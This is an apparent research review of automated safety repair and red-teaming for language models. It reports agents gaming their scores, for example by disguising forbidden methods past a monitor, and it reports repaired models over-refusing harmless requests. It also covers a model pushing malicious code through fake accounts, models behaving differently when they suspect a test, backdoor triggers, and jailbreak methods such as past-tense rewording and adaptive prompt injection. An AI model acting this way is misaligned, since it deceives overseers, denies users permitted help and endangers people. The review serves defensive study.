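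On unfamiliar categories, the repaired model gave in to mistaken users 5.3% of the time and was overly defensive in 1.1% of harmless cases. When the agent put 20 examples in the prompt instead of training the model, the failure rate was 35%. For nested jailbreaks, Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They used Bloom to generate ten times as many requests as needed, then trained the model on corrected answers to the worst tenth. That model failed 19% of the time on the validation set and 12.7% on unfamiliar categories, well short of the goal. They attribute A3's better results to its adaptive search and its adjustments to the data mix.

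The results were less impressive on benchmarks written by other researchers. Sycophancy fell from 68% to 42%, and the score for political neutrality rose from 45.7% to 70.4%, with little change on two difficult exams. These are large gains, but 42% is still far above the 5.3% sycophancy rate on A3's own test. Differences in how the two tests measure sycophancy may partly explain the gap. Another likely reason is that A3 generated its own final test, so even the unfamiliar categories came from the same initial description of the failure.

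A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, lost general abilities much more easily. With the settings that had worked for Qwen, its score on MMLU-Pro fell from 46% to 12%. The agent avoided this by using ordinary data for 85% of the training, but then sycophancy fell by only about two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing safety data into a model's general post-training instead of adding it afterwards.

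### Agents that choose the training method

A3 follows a fixed sequence and relies mainly on supervised fine-tuning. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on agents that choose the training method themselves. The paper covers ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, Chen, Wen and Kirchner picked an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that did badly on it.

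Four agents first survey the research literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then work on the failure in parallel. Each proposes a method, writes a short paper on it, and trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. A separate program scores the result and posts it where all five agents can see it. The agents repeat this process for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising.

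The agents are not allowed to train the target model on benchmark questions, or on text that they or any larger model wrote. Without the second rule, an agent could simply have the target imitate Claude. A monitoring model reads the code before each run and rejects methods that break the rules or differ from their written description.

For each benchmark $b$, the score measures how much of the distance to a perfect result the training has covered:

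$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that improves from 40% to 85% has closed $0.45/0.60 = 75\%$ of the gap to 100%. Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the agents maximise the geometric mean of the fractions closed. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, its ordinary average is 63% but its geometric mean is 43%. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, its score is zero. An agent therefore can't do well by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

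According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues tested the repairs in three further ways. First, they hid one benchmark per failure from the agents, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten. Second, they used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents a scenario and talks to the target over several turns, and a judge scores the target's worst behaviour. The repaired models did better for almost every failure and conversation length. Third, they repeated the training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. The Petri audits are probably the best evidence of the three, because the team did not use them to select methods, whereas the hidden benchmarks helped decide which methods to audit and to try on the larger models.

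When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Using several benchmarks with different sources and formats seems to make a repair broader, just as using several attack families makes a test broader.

The agents' ideas were much less varied than their benchmarks. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly DPO. A search this narrow would miss failures, but the narrowness seems to have done less harm here, perhaps because a repair needs only one working method. Across the ten failures, scores kept rising while the variety of ideas stayed flat or declined slightly.

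### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods for the same benchmarks, allowing up to eight hours per proposal. The participants submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and trained the target model with it three times. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

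The most striking figures are for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. However, the agents' figure averages only the best methods from several runs, one of which included more than 150 attempts, while the human figure averages the proposals of six researchers, including the weak ones. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that the best person closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

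Even that smaller lead comes partly from how the comparison was run. The agents learned from every result, while the human researchers never saw their scores and could not revise their methods, even when a method scored zero for damaging general abilities too much. Picking the best of many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of three percentage points, the best one would look about eight points better than it was.

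For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same answers under pressure as it gives without pressure. They differed mainly in their refinements. The result is therefore better evidence that fast, repeated experiments help than that Claude has better ideas than researchers. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison of agents and researchers. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference to their scores.

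### Failures that already have a benchmark

By 11 November 2026, the study had a new title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, which dropped the word "reliably" and limited the claim to failures that people have already defined and learned to measure. This is a substantial limit. The agents can try 150 repairs in two days because each attempt gets a score within about an hour, but there is no score to improve for a failure that nobody has noticed. For example, nobody could have told an agent to reduce GPT-4o's flattery before noticing it.

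Chen and colleagues raise a related problem: some failures appear only after an agent has worked for days. A benchmark for these may be possible, but each measurement would take many long runs, which would slow the loop. Most of their experiments used small models and short tasks, and they did not check whether the repairs last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Optimizing a measurable target can also harm whatever the measurement leaves out. The study rejected any method that clearly lowered scores in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. But the instruction-following test had only 200 questions, so the check could catch only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores on that test fell for all ten reported methods, and five of the drops were between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but together they suggest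 a real decline in instruction following that the check was too coarse to catch.

Some agents also tried to raise the score dishonestly. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for this. In 26 of them, the agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, it wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so agents that tried harder might escape it more often.

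In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. The agent could write training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, the best of which used about 2,400 examples. On a Petri audit of all ten failures, the resulting model scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The agent had optimised for this audit, which probably makes its result look better than it is. Still, getting that close to the released model with so few examples suggests that agents can help repair large models too, at least on failures the audit measures.

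### Restoring safety training that someone had removed

A smaller experiment from November 2026 shows how a score can favour a model that is too cautious. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B whose refusals someone had stripped out. The agent had one graphics card and 12 hours to make the model safe again. It wrote its own example conversations, fine-tuned the model on them, checked the result against 338 questions, and began again from the stripped model with different data. A further 337 questions were reserved for the final test. Another OpenAI model graded each answer three times:

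| Final test | Official Gemma | Stripped Gemma | Repaired Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help, of 663 judgments | 26 (3.9%) | 470 (70.9%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Harmless requests refused, of 348 judgments | 8 (2.3%) | 0 | 25 (7.2%) |
| Combined score | 79.5 | 45.5 | 93.3 |

The chosen version used only 1,098 distinct conversations. It gave harmful help less often than Google's own release but refused harmless requests about three times as often. Skye and Eam had set a limit of five percentage points on the increase in such refusals, and the model met it during development but exceeded it on the final test. Its combined score was still well above that of Google's release, because four of the score's five components reward other things, such as giving a valid reason for refusing.

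Both sets of questions came from XSTest and StrongREJECT, so the final test used new questions of the same kind. Even so, the agent's choice did not fully generalize. Skye and Eam recommend testing on unseen families of scenarios and having people review the results. They also think that many aspects of alignment, perhaps most, depend on context and are hard to quantify.

### Anvil's search for jailbreaks

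AI agents are well suited to searching for jailbreaks because the target's safeguards respond immediately to every attempt. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. The goal, recorded in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), covered only the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons.

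Anthropic declared the goal met in October. The test used eight questions from the bounty programme and three generations of classifiers, making 24 combinations. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that the system found a more serious jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) cautions that results on such a specific set of challenges do not show that the system is better than human experts in general.

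In November, Anthropic named the system Anvil and published results from other areas. The details here come from 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement. Anvil runs many Claude sessions in parallel, and each adapts its requests to the target's replies. In cybersecurity, it got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours on each. A team of outside experts tried 22 of the combinations and reported success in 11, but in nine of those 11 they used a helper model with weaker safeguards or none, which broke the rules of the test.

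Anvil also looked for ways to make models reveal their private reasoning, which Anthropic hides from users. It found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, compared with about 102,200 for human experts. The worst leaks each side found were about equally serious, so Anvil's advantage here was that it worked faster and succeeded on more tasks.

Its coverage is less impressive. Anthropic took samples of the human and Anvil attacks from the biology tests and had Claude sort them into 54 strategies:

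| Found by | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Both people and Anvil | 30 |
| People only | 18 |
| Anvil only | 6 |

The human testers as a group used 48 of the 54 strategies. Anvil used 36, missing more than a third of those people had found, but it was better at making strategies work. It had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 strategies that both used, and the six that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people used. The counts depend on how finely Claude divided the strategies and on which attacks were in the samples, but they still give a developer a reason to keep the bug bounty. A strategy that works poorly now may work better on the next model, and a developer who relied on Anvil alone might never have tested it.

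Anvil succeeds more often when it runs on a stronger Claude model. When Anthropic left Claude's own safeguards on for the attacking model, they blocked up to 97% of the test sessions, most of them at the first request. An outsider with ordinary access to Claude would therefore have trouble running the same search.

### Using the findings to repair a filter

Anthropic used Anvil to improve the classifiers that stop private reasoning from leaking. The team built a library of 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Testing with the library takes three hours instead of about a day and still ranks versions of the safeguards in the same order, so developers can quickly tell whether a change helped.

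智东西 reports three measures of the improvement. When the team replayed a fixed set of attacks, the share that the classifiers missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. When Anvil could adapt its attacks, it needed about three times as many requests to get a substantial leak in half of its sessions. The number rose from 2,631 to 9,003 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Claude Fable 5.1. In real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning fell from 18.6% to 8.1% for Claude Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero for Fable 5.1. Anthropic had introduced other defences in the same period, so this last result can't be attributed to the classifiers alone.

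The first two measures show very different degrees of progress. The old attacks had almost stopped working, but an adaptive attacker still succeeded with roughly three times the effort. The increase helps because more requests cost the attacker more and give the developer more chances to notice the attack.

These gains came from repairing a filter, so an attacker who gets past it still reaches an unchanged model, as with the classifiers in *Rapid Response*. To repair the model itself, Anthropic would have to turn Anvil's findings into training data for it and then check, as A3 does, for over-refusal and lost abilities.

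## Testing whether a repair holds against new attacks

A developer can quickly test a repaired model by replaying the attacks used in training, but passing this test is weak evidence that the repair will hold against new ones. Hiring skilled people to break the model is a much more demanding test, though it takes weeks and can still miss a failure that occurs once in a million conversations.

### Six tests, from weak to strong

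| Test | What passing shows | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed training attacks | The model has learned its training examples | Everything else |
| New attacks from the same family | The repair covers a strategy, beyond particular wordings | Other strategies |
| Held-out attack families | The repair carries over to some strategies absent from training | Attacks designed against this model |
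| Adaptive attackers | A search that could adjust to the defence failed within its budget | Larger budgets, and strategies outside the search |
| Skilled people | Motivated experts failed in the time they had | More time, and failures nobody looked for |
| Real use | The developer has noticed no failures among actual users | Unnoticed failures, and new kinds of use |

Results on old and new attacks can differ greatly. By the inequality from Damianakis and Psounis, leaving attack families out of a test never lowers the measured robustness. Gemini 2.5 resisted most replayed injections but very few from a new TAP search on the calendar tool. The same pattern appears in failures without an attacker. In *Teaching Claude Why*, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve behaviour in separate audits.

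### A rewording that safety training had missed

An attack can be very simple and still be new to a model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had a language model reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They tried up to 20 versions of each request and counted the attack as successful if any version worked. On GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 1% to 88%, and a single attempt was enough for 57% of requests. On R2D2, which had been trained against GCG, it rose from 23% to 98%. Questions about the future worked less well, succeeding on 61% of requests for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

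In the same set-up, a different judge found that GCG suffixes taken from an open model worked on only 1% of requests to GPT-4o, while the past-tense attack worked on 65%. A developer who had tested only the GCG suffixes would have thought the model nearly safe.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then repaired GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it to refuse 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 requests. They tested it on the other 50, and varied how much ordinary conversation they mixed in:

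| Refusals as a share of the training data | Requests broken by past-tense rewording | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The gap was easy to close once someone knew about it, but closing it completely made the model refuse at least a fifth of the borderline harmless requests. The repaired model had passed a test with new attacks from the same family. The experiment did not include other kinds of rewording, so it gives no evidence that the model learned to recognise harmful requests more generally.

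OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, still complied with 84% and 78% of requests reworded in the past tense, although many of their answers were too general to help an attacker much. Two years later, Hu and colleagues still cited the past tense as a gap in adversarially trained models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion were puzzled that refusal training often carries over to other languages but had not carried over to the past tense. Nobody can reliably predict which changes to a request will get past refusal training, so developers have to test for them.

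### People with half an hour

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave experienced red-teamers a chat window and four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Up to three people tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, working separately for at most 30 minutes each. A success counted only if a reviewer and then GPT-4o agreed that the answer was harmful. The team also ran six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, on three of the models:

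| Defence | Requests broken by any of six automated attacks | Requests broken by people |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA, which trains refusals at later points in an answer | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet, a closed model with circuit breakers | 0% (its developers' own tests) | 70.4% |

Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average. People broke Cygnet more often than the open circuit-breaker model, so even the automated ranking of the defences was wrong. Cygnet's 0% came from separate tests, possibly with a different system prompt, but a different set-up is unlikely to explain a 70-point gap.

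The experiment shows that all four defences were weak against multi-turn conversations, which any user can have. It can't show that people are better attackers than programs, because about 92% of the successful conversations took more than one turn and all six automated attacks were limited to one. Some of the programs could also read the model's weights, which the people could not, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that human testing costs orders of magnitude more.

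Automated attackers such as X-Teaming have since learned to do this too, so a developer no longer needs people to discover this particular weakness.

The testers also noticed over-refusal that XSTest would miss, because it tests single questions and not whole conversations. One reported that the model with circuit breakers could answer a question about what doctors do, then produce gibberish when its own answer mentioned disease. Another found that the model with latent adversarial training went on to refuse harmless questions after refusing a harmful one. These are impressions from a handful of people.

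### Twelve defences against attackers that adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, the team picked the attack it expected to work best from three options: an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, a gradient search, and a search in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attacks. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest. The team checked the successes by hand.

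The results for ten of the defences, as shares of test cases in which an adaptive attack succeeded, were:

| Type | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | over 90% each |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Added instructions | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% each |
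| Added instructions | RPO | 98% |

The other two defences rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about, and adaptive attacks got past both. Against MELON, one of the two, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know about the check and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

The training-based results are the most relevant to the loop of attack and repair. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist prompt injections, had let through 2% of a standard set of fixed attacks. Most of the attacks that beat the trained models imitated system-level instructions, which suggests a shared weakness. Nasr and colleagues compare this with early work on images, where training on fixed or weak attacks failed as soon as the attacker adapted. Only training that kept searching for new attacks against the current model produced real robustness, and only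 against the kinds of attack it searched for.

The experiment is therefore strong evidence against collecting attacks once and fine-tuning on them. It is much weaker evidence against training a defender alongside a learning attacker, because none of the three training-based defences had done that at anything near GPT-Red's scale. Xu and colleagues call fine-tuning "a fundamental and durable form of robustness", since the protection is in the weights and adds little overhead to each answer, but that protection was not durable in these tests.

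The filters failed instead because many successful injections read like ordinary office instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text. The search also received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt, which a real attacker would often not have. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth using because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

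These tests are arguably too strict. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored the resources an attack requires and do not accept a defence as secure if a cluster of chips can break it in a day. That is the usual standard in computer security, and it makes sense when one successful attack is enough to cause serious harm. But if a company can spot and ban an account after its first hundred suspicious requests, a defence that raises the number of attempts needed from ten to 10,000 is valuable even though it eventually fails. A developer who makes this argument should report the number of attempts, as Anthropic did in its tests with Anvil.

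On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers collectively broke every case. But hundreds of people with different ideas have an advantage over one search. Against circuit breakers, the attacker trained by reinforcement learning broke every request, while Li's human testers broke 51.7%. The two tests had different time limits and rules for success, so testing with one kind of attacker can't replace testing with the other.

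### What recurring contests add

People are finding the newest models harder to break. Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of Gray Swan, told *Fortune* that contestants in the company's first public contest, in September 2024, jailbroke some open models within minutes and the best-protected models usually within about a day. He says developers have since made their models substantially more robust (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Gray Swan works for those developers, but his account is consistent with GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks from the company's contests.

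Contests have to be repeated because old attacks become outdated. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from Reflection AI, lists rounds of Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August. A larger contest in the autumn targeted complete agent products and offered $300,000 in prizes, compared with $40,000 for the first round.

Attacks can succeed less often in a contest even if the model's training has not improved. The public contests use versions with safeguards switched on, so a new filter can produce the same improvement as a repair to the model. Fredrikson also told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. A model will look more robust if the best attackers don't take part.

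Contestants in the late-2025 round also showed no sign of running out of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, including the most robust. If contestants had been exhausting a small set of weaknesses, the rise should have levelled off. However, the organisers removed only exact duplicates, and some attack templates worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so some of the successes probably came from reusing the same few ideas in new scenarios.

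### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose a repaired model gets through 10,000 test conversations without a failure. If each conversation fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ conversations is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

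| Clean conversations | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test can't show this. This makes it hard to confirm that a repair fixed a rare failure. An unrepaired model that fails on average once in 10,000 conversations has a 37% chance of passing a test of 10,000 conversations. An imperfect judge also raises the bound, from 0.03% to about 0.033% if it catches 90% of failures.

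The larger problem is that the tests may not resemble real use. Ten thousand variations on one request are closer to one test than to 10,000 independent tests. A set of hostile prompts may overstate how often the model fails with ordinary users and understate how often it fails against an attacker who adapts.

The break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests illustrate both difficulties. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. That is about one in 47,000, so a random sample of 10,000 of those transcripts would have had about an 80% chance of containing none. The scan also missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth incident.

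Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. A simple filter selected the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. But all four had occurred in evaluations built by one outside partner, with the same kind of misconfiguration, so millions of clean runs in other environments would not have revealed the problem.

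### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Counting failures loses information, because a prompt that produced a safe answer may have come close to producing an unsafe one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. For each query $x$, they measure the elicitation probability $p(x)$, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They estimate it by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer.

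Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The method converts each probability into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

and relies on a result from extreme value theory, the mathematics of rare events such as record floods. For many distributions, the score $\psi_n$ that only one query in $n$ exceeds lies close to a straight line when plotted against $\log n$:

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

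Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the worst 1 in 1,000 has at least 1%. Then $-\log p$ falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, when $n$ grows tenfold. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%. A developer could make this forecast even if every answer in the test had been safe.

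Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for help making 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72%. Forecasts also worked fairly well for multiple-choice tests of power-seeking and self-preservation, where the queries were not hostile.

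A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the fit depends on only ten queries, so an unlucky sample can distort it. The experiments did not go beyond about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas popular products handle billions of queries. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt.

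This last assumption means that the developer needs fresh queries to test a repaired model. Training on the ten worst of the old queries would lower the scores that determine the line, so the forecast could improve much more than the model did.

### Triggers that a search will not guess

Both the bound and the forecast fail if a behaviour appears only under a condition that no test includes. Hubinger and colleagues studied an extreme case in 2024 by training models to misbehave when their input contained a particular trigger. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better instead of removing it.

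Suppose a search finds inputs that resemble the trigger closely enough to set off the behaviour, and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. That training can either remove the behaviour or narrow it to the exact trigger. In both cases, the success rate of the next search falls to zero.

Random search is very unlikely to find an arbitrary trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{20}$ possible four-token sequences, so a billion random guesses would have about a one in 100 billion chance of including the right one. Looking inside the model is more promising, since Sheshadri and colleagues removed some backdoors without knowing the triggers.

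Researchers deliberately put the triggers in Hubinger's models. The result shows that safety training can fail to remove triggered behaviour, but not that ordinary training creates it. A malicious person who can tamper with training data is the more immediate concern.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that can tell tests from real use has a natural trigger of this kind. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that it considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise tests could look harmless during evaluation and act differently afterwards.

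The size of the problem depends on how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model fails 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96% of test runs, the measured failure rate is

$$0.96 \times 0.1\% + 0.04 \times 5\% \approx 0.3\%$$

If the model is suspicious in only 5% of real conversations, its failure rate in them is about 4.8%, or 16 times the rate in the test. Looking only at the runs where the model isn't suspicious is of limited help, because a test of 1,000 runs would include just 40 of them. Even if the model failed in none of those 40, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in such runs would be 7.2%.

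These failure rates are invented, and real ones are scarce. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal states suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. The 43% figure is lower than AISI's 96% partly because it includes only cases in which the model's choices were affected, whereas AISI counted cases in which the model merely considered that it might be in a test. cheema complains that the card hardly estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

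Researchers can change a model's internal activations to weaken its sense of being tested, then check whether it behaves differently. Outside evaluators usually can't do this because they lack access to the activations. Apollo Research argues that they need this access.

During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Newer models did better when the researchers recreated the situation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the test. If the models did better because they recognised the test, the improvement may not carry over to real use.

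A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation is a weak excuse for bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that attacks because it has wrongly concluded that its targets are simulated can make the same mistake outside a test.
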